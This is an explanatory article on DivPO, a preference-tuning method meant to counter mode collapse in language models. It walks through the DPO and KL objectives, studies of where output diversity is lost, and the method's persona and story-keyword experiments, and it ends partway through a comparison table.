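# Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO): keeping output diversity during preference tuning

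## Why do language models give fewer different answers after preference tuning?

*Preference tuning* is the stage of training in which a language model learns to favour responses that people, or a model of their judgement, rate higher. It improves the model's answers but also tends to make them more alike. To counter this, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed DivPO, a way of training a model to give varied answers as well as good ones. The paper came out of Meta in January 2025 and was last revised in May.

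In the DivPO paper, researchers asked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The model named the character "Astrid" in more than 10% of 10,000 replies, although nothing in the prompt favours that name. Researchers call this *mode collapse*, which means that the model concentrates its probability on a few of the many acceptable responses.

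Newer models also repeat themselves. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%.

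This loss of variety is a problem for people who want fiction, and a bigger one for brainstorming, where a hundred people might ask the same model the same question and get only a handful of ideas between them. It also matters when developers use a model's output as training data, because the next model won't be trained on the kinds of answers the first one leaves out.

### How preference tuning works

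A language model begins as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers, making it an *instruct model* that follows instructions. Preference tuning usually comes next. In its older form, a *reward model* scores how good each response to a prompt is, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The training also penalises the model for drifting away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference tuning.

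Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reinforcement-learning loop and learns straight from pairs of responses. Each pair has a *chosen* response, $y_c$, and a *rejected* one, $y_r$, and training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\, h(y_c) - \beta\, h(y_r)\right), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

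Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen reference model. The logarithm of their ratio, $h(y)$, is positive when training has made $y$ more likely and negative when less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues use 0.1 in all their DivPO experiments.

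At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula does not include other responses to the same prompt, however good they are.

### Why the objective narrows the output

Without the anchor, maximising expected reward gives a model no reason to vary its answers. Suppose two stories both score 0.9. A model that writes each half the time earns 0.9 on average, and so does a model that only ever writes one of them. If one story scores 0.899 instead, the best policy is never to write it. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that putting all the probability on a single top-scoring response always maximises expected reward.

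The usual safeguard is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in the notation used here is:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

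The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the tuned model shifts probability towards responses that are unlikely under the reference model. (The DivPO paper prints its version with the sign of the penalty reversed, which would reward drift. The solution it goes on to state is the correct one.)

Collecting terms turns the objective into a constant minus $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals

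$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(R(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The sign $\propto$ hides a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. That constant drops out in a comparison of two responses, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\left(\frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain the problem. Two cases at $\beta = 0.1$ show how it works.

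If $a$ scores 0.1 higher than $b$ and $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds in favour of $a$ by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. A gap of 0.5 would multiply them by about 148. Small differences in score, some of which may be just noise in the reward model, therefore become large differences in probability, and a smaller $\beta$ makes them larger.

Now suppose $a$ and $b$ are equally good, but the reference model produces $a$ 100 times as often as $b$. The reward difference is zero, so the exponential is exp(0) = 1 for any $\beta$, and the odds stay at 100 to 1. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the rare response would need a reward higher by 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which adds reward to good responses that are rare under the reference model.

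So the penalty preserves whatever skew already exists among good answers. It does not even it out.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the expected-reward term and treats the KL penalty only as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the penalised objective as a whole, because under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for every correct answer, even the exact optimum tends to be concentrated on a few answers. The two views are still similar, since both imply that a better optimiser would not help.

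DPO has the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, and the bracket in the DPO loss is the difference between two such rewards.

Human raters may also contribute to the loss of diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour the response a base model would be more likely to produce, even when the responses are matched for correctness. If a reward model learns this preference, it will give common answers extra reward. An extra reward of 0.1 would raise the odds of a common answer over a rarer one from 100 to 1 to roughly 270 to 1.

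### Which stage of training loses the variety

The formula doesn't show how much of the skew exists before preference tuning begins. Earlier studies each examined particular methods and identified different causes. One pointed to DPO, another to the reward step, and a third to SFT. In 2026 researchers could follow a single model family step by step because the Allen Institute for AI releases the intermediate checkpoints and training data for its Olmo models.

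In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories. They measured *semantic diversity*, how much the answers differ in meaning, by the average distance between numerical representations of that meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

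| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The training data seem to determine the stage at which a model loses variety. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two teacher models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage, which left DPO little to remove. Instruct drew on more sources and lost much more during DPO. The two are not directly comparable, though, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the figure of −38 combines a collapse with a partial recovery. RL-Zero has the drawback of lower accuracy, as its variants solve 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while Think solves 93%.

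Measuring only the variety of words would have missed much of this loss of diversity. On story prompts, Think's *lexical diversity*, the variety in the words used, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while its semantic diversity, the variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost diversity is also no loss in quality, because wrong answers add variety too. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, less than 10% of the drop remained on the coding test HumanEval, but 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Less variety among correct answers is a drawback even in mathematics, where it makes majority voting less useful. Taking the majority answer of 16 samples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's samples were nearly identical and it had less room to improve.

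In a study of fiction, DPO accounted for a larger share of the lost diversity. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of published stories and sampled five continuations of each. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the variance in style from one story to another was 6.03 times the human level in the base model, 0.84 times after SFT and 0.49 times after DPO. Most of that fall came at SFT, but some of it may reflect a change of prompt, because the base model received the raw text and the later checkpoints received a chat instruction. Repeated continuations of the *same* opening are closer to the "Astrid" problem, and for these most of the fall came at DPO. Variance was 0.83 of the base level after SFT and around 0.4 after DPO, where it stayed through the final round of reinforcement learning.

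These results suggest that even if preference tuning did not reduce diversity any further, much of the collapse caused by SFT would remain. Reversing it requires training that favours rare good answers, which DivPO attempts to do.

The lighthouse stories suggest that a small amount of data can narrow a model's answers. Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data for their 11 words and found them in about 4% of the stories used after pretraining. The share rose by stage, from 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data (counting only chosen responses) and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. This fits the idea that preference tuning amplifies a small skew, but it is a correlation, and nobody retrained the model without those stories to check.

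Fine-tuning can sometimes make a model's answers more diverse. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, then divided it by the same chance for humans. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruct models started between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on roughly 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level. Training on too little data could make the match with humans worse. On the US General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B began at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before coming back down.

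Their mathematics also allows models to be too diverse, and they found some that were. Small models that they trained from scratch on an artificial language came out too diverse when the training samples were smallest. On programming problems, two Qwen models were more varied than human programmers before any tuning, and SFT brought them closer to the human level. These results concern imitation of human answers, but with preference tuning, part of the gap can remain however much data one adds, because the optimum $\pi^*$ need not match the human distribution.

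### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

Raising the *sampling temperature* is the simplest way to make answers more varied without changing training, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) with its $1/T$ power and rescales, so a higher $T$ flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 1.4, odds of 100 to 1 between two tokens shrink to about 27 to 1, even if the first is sensible and the second is nonsensical. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised the temperature on the persona prompt, the names became more evenly distributed and the quality scores fell.

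In tests on 14 models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that many valid tokens rank far below the top, mixed in with invalid ones. A higher temperature takes probability from the top-ranked tokens, but much of it goes to invalid tokens before the rare valid ones get a useful share. Cutting off the lowest-ranked tokens does not solve this, because a cutoff strict enough to remove the invalid tokens also removes valid ones. Small errors also compound over a long answer. If each token had a 1% chance of spoiling the text, a 100-token answer would come out intact only about 37% of the time.

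Banning the overused answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which covers 20 models and 44,782 stories, found that lists of forbidden names only shift the concentration onto other names. In the same study, a procedure that drafts names, checks them and rejects repeats cut the concentration by 95% without retraining. This is workable for names because a program can pick them out and count them, but it is less clear how to do the same for plots.

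## How does DivPO choose its training pairs?

DivPO keeps the DPO loss but changes the training pairs. Developers usually build DPO pairs by taking the response with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest reward as rejected. DivPO instead takes an unusual high-reward response as chosen and a common low-reward response as rejected.

### From a pool of responses to a pair

For each training prompt $x$, Lanchantin and colleagues build a pair in four steps:

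1. The model generates $N$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_N$, which form the *response pool*. They used 100 per prompt for story keywords and 32 for general instructions.
2. A reward model gives each response a score, $s_i = \text{RM}(x, y_i)$.
3. The *reward threshold*, $\rho$, marks off a chosen set $Y_c$ at the top of the reward range and a rejected set $Y_r$ at the bottom.
4. A *diversity criterion*, $D$, scores how unusual each response is. The most unusual member of $Y_c$ becomes the chosen response, and the least unusual member of $Y_r$ becomes the rejected one.

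In symbols, with $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ for the highest and lowest scores in the pool:

$$Y_c = \{y_i : s_i \ge s_{\max} - \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})\}, \qquad Y_r = \{y_i : s_i \le s_{\min} + \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})\}$$

$$y_c = \arg\max_{y_i \in Y_c} D(y_i, Y_c), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{y_i \in Y_r} D(y_i, Y_r)$$

The model then trains on $y_c$ and $y_r$ with the ordinary DPO loss. At $\rho = 0$, only the best and worst responses qualify, which gives the usual DPO pair. At $\rho = 0.5$, the two sets meet in the middle of the range, so every response belongs to one of them. For $\rho$ up to 0.5, the chosen response never scores lower than the rejected one.

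### A worked example

This example uses an invented pool of eight responses. Each response's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole response, so values closer to zero mean more common responses.

| Response | Reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.180 | −8 |
| B | 0.175 | −12 |
| C | 0.170 | −15 |
| D | 0.160 | −19 |
| E | 0.135 | −24 |
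| F | 0.105 | −9 |
| G | 0.100 | −14 |
| H | 0.080 | −21 |

The rewards span 0.10. At $\rho = 0.3$, a response therefore needs at least 0.15 to enter the chosen set and at most 0.11 to enter the rejected set. If low probability is the measure of diversity, the pairs are:

| ρ | Chosen set | Rejected set | Pair | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | H | A over H | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | A, B, C, D | F, G, H | D over F | 0.055 |
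| 0.5 | A, B, C, D, E | F, G, H | E over F | 0.030 |

With DPO's pair, the model learns to favour A, the most common response in the pool, over H, one of the rarest. A is already about 440,000 times as likely as H, and training widens that gap. With DivPO's pair at $\rho = 0.3$, the model learns to favour D over F, even though F starts out about 22,000 times as likely. D scores only 0.02 less than A, so choosing it instead of A sacrifices little reward.

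The drawbacks are greater at $\rho = 0.5$. E scores a quarter less than A and only 0.03 more than F, a gap that could be an error in the reward model. The DPO loss has no term for the size of the reward gap, so at the start of training this doubtful pair counts as much as A over H.

Because $\rho$ is a share of the reward range and not of the responses, a single outlier can also change the result. Suppose the model generates a ninth response that is gibberish and gets a reward of 0. At $\rho = 0.3$, the minimum reward for the chosen set drops to 0.126, so E now qualifies, and the gibberish is the only response in the rejected set. The pair becomes E over gibberish, and the model no longer learns to avoid F.

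### Three measures of how unusual a response is

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three diversity criteria. The simplest is the negative log-probability, $D(y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which needs no comparison with the rest of the pool. However, it measures how rare the exact wording is rather than how rare the idea is. If a model can tell the lighthouse story in a thousand ways, each version may have a low probability even though the model writes that story more often than any other. Typos and strange phrasing also lower the probability, so the method depends on the reward model to keep responses containing them out of the chosen set.

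Length affects this criterion too, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. A response of ten tokens with a 45% chance each has a log-probability of about −8, while one of 30 tokens with a 61% chance each has about −15. The longer response counts as more unusual, although each of its tokens was easier to predict. Lanchantin and colleagues divided the log-probability by length for the personas but used the total for the story keywords, where every answer should have five words. In their experiment with general instructions, answers at $\rho = 0.5$ were about twice as long as DPO's, which is consistent with a bias towards length but doesn't establish one.

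Another criterion is *inverse word frequency*, which treats a response as unusual if its words are rare in the set. For personas, the researchers picked one attribute at random (name, city or occupation) and counted how often each value occurred among the valid replies. For story keywords, they averaged the frequency of all the words in a response. Counting words would catch the overuse of "Astrid", but it misses synonyms. In a set of stories about lighthouses, a story about a "beacon" would count as unusual even if it had the same plot. The criterion therefore rewards lexical diversity, which can rise while semantic diversity falls, as it did in Olmo 3 Think.

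For the last criterion, a language model judges the responses. The researchers gave Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct a numbered list of responses and asked for the "most unique" one, and used a similar prompt to find the least unique. They told the model to consider unique words, word rarity and phrase structure, which mostly concern wording, although such a judge could in principle also recognise a familiar plot in new words. They asked for a number without an explanation, so they could not see why the model chose a response. This criterion also takes more compute, because it needs extra calls to a model about 50 times the size of the one being trained.

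All three criteria can only pick from the responses the model generates. A response that appears once in 1,000 samples has about a 10% chance of being in a pool of 100 and about a 3% chance of being in a pool of 32.

### Offline and online training

In *offline training*, developers sample all the pools from the starting model, build the pairs once and then train on them. In *online training*, they sample new pools from the current model and build new pairs at every training step, using that step's batch of prompts. Online training takes more computing because it involves repeatedly generating and scoring pools. Lanchantin and colleagues used both methods for personas but only offline training for story keywords, where scoring required a reward model.

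The difference matters more for DivPO than for DPO, because which responses count as rare changes during training. Suppose that after some steps D's log-probability has risen from −19 to −7 and F's has fallen from −9 to −16, while the others have not changed. An offline dataset still contains the pair D over F, so training keeps raising D's probability even though D is now the most common response in the pool. A fresh pool at $\rho = 0.3$ gives the pair C over G instead, because C is now the rarest good response and G is the most common poor one.

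Online training tends to make the collapse worse in ordinary DPO, because a model with less varied output also produces less varied training data. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. They proved that if developers keep replacing the reference model with the current model, and raters rank the responses consistently, all the probability ends up on the top response. Keeping the reference model fixed prevents total collapse, but the model still becomes more concentrated as more of the training data comes from its own output. They found similar behaviour in DPO. Online DivPO has the same loop, but its selection rule works against the collapse by passing over whichever good responses are currently common.

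### Do equally good responses become equally likely?

Lanchantin and colleagues wanted good responses to be more likely than poor ones, and all high-reward responses to have similar probabilities. The second aim motivates the selection rule, but they do not prove that DivPO achieves it, and the loss does not guarantee it.

In the worked example, A and D both belong to the chosen set at $\rho = 0.3$, so they can't form a pair. Training raises D relative to F, but the loss for that pair does not contain A. D may well gain on A, though the method does not determine by how much.

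At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would leave A about 73,000 times as likely as D. For the two to be equally likely, D's reward would have to be 0.1 × (19 − 8) = 1.1 higher than A's, but the rewards in the pool span only 0.10. GX-Chen and colleagues give extra reward to rare responses above a quality threshold, which closes this gap by construction, but DivPO makes no such correction.

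Chen and colleagues studied how the choice of responses to compare affects DPO's optimum. In their model, each pair consists of two independent draws, and response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$. They proved that the optimum is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all responses if and only if the preferences follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each response has a single score $r$ and $P_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$. If real preferences worked like this, comparing rare responses more often would not change the optimum given unlimited data, and a common good answer would stay more likely than a rare one.

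Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and when they don't, sampling affects DPO's solution. Chen and colleagues showed that a small shift towards more even sampling makes that solution less concentrated. This is encouraging for DivPO, but the result is about a weighted average of the gaps between responses, so it doesn't imply that any two responses become equally likely.

DivPO also violates this theory's assumptions. It picks both responses in a pair from the same pool by a fixed rule and always labels the unusual good response as the winner. If DivPO chose the same pairs but drew each winner at random according to Bradley–Terry preferences, the optimum would be the same as DPO's. Its effect on the optimum must therefore come from the fixed winners as well as the choice of responses.

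*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) cites a warning from Azar and colleagues that DPO can drift too far from the reference model and end up giving a single answer. When the outcome is fixed, so that D beats F in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as D's lead grows, and no finite lead minimises it. In practice, developers limit the drift by stopping training. IPO avoids the problem with a squared loss, which penalises a lead that is too large as well as one that is too small.

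The persona experiment is closer to the stated aim because all valid replies are equally good by definition. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it had the required format and 0 if it did not. Under the general rule, every valid reply would go into the chosen set and every invalid one into the rejected set, so a valid "Astrid" persona could never be rejected. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used all the valid replies as both the chosen and rejected sets, so that a rare valid persona could be paired against a common one. They also added pairs in which a valid reply was chosen over an invalid one, to preserve the format.

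Even here, the loss keeps falling after the two personas become equally likely. If the common persona starts out 100 times as likely as the rare one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49 by the time they are equally likely, then falls further as the rare persona becomes the more likely of the two. Offline training could therefore replace one dominant persona with another if it ran for long enough. Online training corrects for this because a persona that becomes too common will start to be the rejected response in training pairs. Equal probability is therefore a plausible balance point for two responses that both keep appearing in the pool, but nobody has proved that this holds for thousands of responses.

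### Changing the penalty instead

Other researchers have tried to preserve diversity by changing the loss. *f-DPO* and *Soft Preference Learning* change the constraint that ties the model to its reference, while DivPO changes the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats this constraint and the choice of data as separate parts of DPO.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, introduced f-DPO, which replaces the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance between the two models. With $u(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the loss becomes

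$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta f'(u(y_c)) - \beta f'(u(y_r))\right)$$

where the function $f'$ depends on the measure. The usual penalty, or *reverse KL*, has $f'(u) = \log u + 1$ and gives back DPO. *Forward KL*, which swaps the two models in the formula, has $f'(u) = -1/u$. If the chosen response goes from 10 to 100 times its reference probability, $\log u$ rises by 2.3 but $-1/u$ rises by only 0.09. There is thus little to gain from piling more probability onto a response that already has plenty.

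Wang and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Forward KL gave the most varied output, scoring 0.210 on a measure of distinct word pairs, compared with 0.151 for reverse KL. But its accuracy on the preference data was only 54.3%, compared with 67.2% for reverse KL and 50% for random guessing. Some of the extra diversity may have come from the model learning less from the preferences.

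Later theory also casts doubt on forward KL as a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that when two responses have equal rewards, the optimal model under forward KL keeps the reference model's odds between them, just as it does under reverse KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how large a reward gap concentrates the model on its best strategy. If the reference model uses that strategy 10% of the time, a gap of 9 times $\beta$ over all the others is enough to raise its share to 90%. Reverse KL needs a gap of only about 4.4 times $\beta$, so forward KL slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

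Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keeps reverse KL but splits it into two terms. One rewards *entropy*, the spread of the model's own output, with weight $\alpha$. The other penalises output that is unlikely under the reference model, with weight $\beta$. The loss and its optimum are:

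$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\left(R(x,y)/\alpha\right)$$

DPO is the case $\alpha = \beta$. Setting $\alpha$ to twice $\beta$ takes the square root of the odds between any two responses in DPO's optimum, so two equally good responses with odds of 100 to 1 end up at 10 to 1. This works like sampling at a temperature of 2, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, and more probable responses stay more probable. In a test with 100 short stories, Slocum and colleagues found that this setting raised diversity about as much as sampling from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, with far fewer garbled words.

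Unlike DivPO, Soft Preference Learning has a known optimum, but it also flattens the odds between good and poor responses. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, doubling $\alpha$ cuts the odds of A over D from about 73,000:1 to 270:1, and the odds of A over the poor response F from 5.8:1 to 2.4:1. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to decline when $\alpha$ was too high and suggested noise in the preference data as one reason. DivPO's reward threshold is meant to avoid this by promoting rare responses only if they score well.

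Selecting pairs this way requires a pool of responses and a score for each, while the other two methods can use existing preference pairs. DivPO also needs a loss that learns from pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues call this its main limitation because it rules out reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO. The approaches can be combined within DPO. For example, a developer could train on DivPO's pairs with the loss from Soft Preference Learning.

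## What did the authors' experiments show, and what do the headline figures mean?

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on personas, stories and general instructions. Each experiment started from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and compared DivPO with DPO. DivPO gave more varied output in all three, but the headline percentages measure different things, and the loss of quality ranges from almost none to a great deal.

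| Experiment | Headline gain over DPO | Variety, DivPO against DPO | Quality, DivPO against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas (online) | 45.6% | 54.14% against 8.54% unique attributes | 99.8% against 99.99% valid replies |
| Story keywords (ρ = 0.3) | 74.6% | 54.3 against 31.1 unique words | 67.7% against 83.5% win rate over the starting model |
| Instructions (ρ = 0.4) | 46.2% | 46.2% more unique words | 42.29% against 41.30% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |

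### How the researchers measured variety

For personas, the authors counted how many different names, cities and occupations appeared. For the other tasks, they sampled several responses to each test prompt (16 for the stories), computed three measures on each set of responses, and averaged each measure over the prompts.

*Unique 1-grams* is the number of different words in the set. Sixteen lists of five keywords contain 80 words, so the highest possible score in that task is 80.

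The *compression ratio* is the size of the joined responses after compression with the program gzip, divided by their size before. Because gzip stores repeated text compactly, a higher ratio means less repetition. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) recommend this measure in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, but they invert the ratio, so a higher value in their paper means more repetition.

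*Entropy* is the average negative log-probability of the sampled responses:

$$\text{Entropy} \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. DivPO's probability criterion uses the same probabilities to select chosen responses, so its training comes close to optimizing for higher entropy directly.

All three depend on wording, and none measures whether two differently worded stories have the same plot. They also depend on length. Shaib and colleagues found that scores based on counting distinct words correlate strongly with text length, and they warn against comparing texts of different lengths. This isn't a problem for the keyword lists, because the researchers scored only the first five words of each response, but it could affect the scores for paragraphs and general answers.

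### Personas

This experiment used a single prompt, the one that produced the name Astrid so often, for both training and testing. The researchers sampled 10,000 replies from each model at a temperature of 1. They divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid replies, those in the required JSON format (a standard layout for structured data).

| Model | Unique attributes (average of three) | Valid replies | Training steps |
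|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.07% | 45.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.22% | 100% | – |
| DPO, offline | 20.44% | 99.3% | 50 |
| DPO, online | 8.54% | 99.99% | 400 |
| DivPO, offline, word frequency | 45.01% | 98.7% | 100 |
| DivPO, online, word frequency | 54.14% | 99.8% | 350 |
| DivPO, online, probability | 46.28% | 98.3% | 50 |

The headline figure of 45.6% is a gain in percentage points, the difference between unique-attribute shares of 54.14% and 8.54%. The higher share is more than six times the lower one. It is also 30 points above the starting model's share, or a little more than double it.

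DPO was a weak baseline here because its pairs set a valid reply against an invalid one. Training on such pairs teaches the model the format but doesn't favor one valid persona over another. DivPO also used pairs with a rare valid persona as the chosen reply and a common one as the rejected reply. The experiment therefore shows that training directly against common personas works much better than not addressing them, which is useful to know but not very surprising.

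The models also trained for different numbers of steps, because the researchers checked each one every 50 steps and chose which checkpoint to keep by its share of valid replies. Online DPO trained for eight times as many steps as offline DPO, which may explain part of its deeper collapse in diversity. Training length cannot explain why online DivPO with the word-frequency criterion beat online DPO, since it trained for almost as long. Online DivPO also did better with word frequency than with probability, but that result is harder to interpret because the word-frequency model trained for 350 steps and the probability model for 50.

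The starting model's 24.07% share of unique values overstates its diversity. Fewer than half of its replies were valid, and a smaller sample tends to have a higher share of unique values because repeats become more common as a sample grows. Converted back into counts, the shares for first names come to about 1,390 different names for the starting model, 2,280 for offline DPO, 1,160 for online DPO and 5,190 for online DivPO with word frequency. Offline DPO therefore produced more names than the starting model, although its share was lower (22.95% against 30.45%). Online DPO produced fewer names than the starting model from more than twice as many valid replies, so its diversity did collapse. The percentages also understate DivPO's improvement over the starting model.

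Some of that variety may be of little use, however. Online DivPO gave more than 4,500 different cities of birth, but the validity check did not test whether a city exists, so a misspelt or invented city would count as a new one. The average score from ArmoRM, the reward model the researchers used to measure quality, was 0.141 for both online DivPO and the starting model. But this average ranged only from 0.134 to 0.142 across all the models, so it may not be sensitive to such errors.

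A strong model may give little variety on such a prompt. GPT-4o's 10,000 replies contained about 255 names, 74 cities and 38 occupations.

### Story keywords

In the second experiment, the researchers prompted models for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. They used Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct to generate 6,000 titles, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained each model offline for 1,000 steps. They scored quality with ArmoRM and reported how often each model's answers scored higher than the starting model's.

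In the same experiment, the untuned starting model wrote a one-paragraph story from each keyword list. The table shows both sets of results for the probability criterion.

| Model | Keywords: unique words (of 80) | Keywords: win rate over starting model | Paragraphs: unique words | Paragraphs: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | – | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
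| DivPO, ρ = 0.01 | 26.2 | 87.9% | 709.4 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 84.1% | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 44.4 | 75.9% | 783.9 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 67.7% | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 64.6 | 53.7% | 844.2 | 0.1581 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 39.7% | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

The headline gain of 74.6% compares DPO with DivPO at ρ = 0.3, where DivPO's win rate is 16 points lower. At ρ = 0.1, the win rates are about the same, and the gain in unique words is about 10%. The gain also depends on the measure. At ρ = 0.3, entropy rose by 76% over DPO, but the compression ratio rose by only 31%.

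Even the 10% gain is uncertain, because the DPO baseline looks odd. At ρ = 0.01, DivPO's pairs should be nearly the same as DPO's, yet the DivPO model used 26.2 unique words against DPO's 31.1, and its win rate was 4 points higher. The other two diversity criteria gave 28.0 and 25.9 unique words at the same ρ. Either the DPO run differed in some other way or results vary this much between runs. If the ρ = 0.01 model were the baseline, the gain at ρ = 0.1 would rise from 10% to 31%, but the win rate would be almost 4 points below the baseline's.

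DivPO looks better when compared with the starting model. At ρ = 0.3, it used 13.6% more unique words than the starting model and beat it in two thirds of comparisons, whereas DPO improved quality but lost a third of the variety. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried DPO with different values of β and the starting model at different temperatures. At any given reward level, DivPO's lists were at least as varied as the baselines'.

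The authors report a 39.6% gain in quality over the starting model, based on a rise in mean reward from 0.1178 to 0.1645. They set the reward to 0 for any response that did not have exactly five words. If the starting model's valid lists scored about 0.16 on average, roughly a quarter of its responses must have broken this rule. Much of the gain could then come from following the rule more often rather than from choosing better words.

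Of the three criteria, the language-model judge gave the worst trade-off between quality and variety, even though it required the most computation. The table compares settings that produced roughly the same variety.

| Criterion | ρ | Unique words | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.2 | 43.0 | 79.1% |
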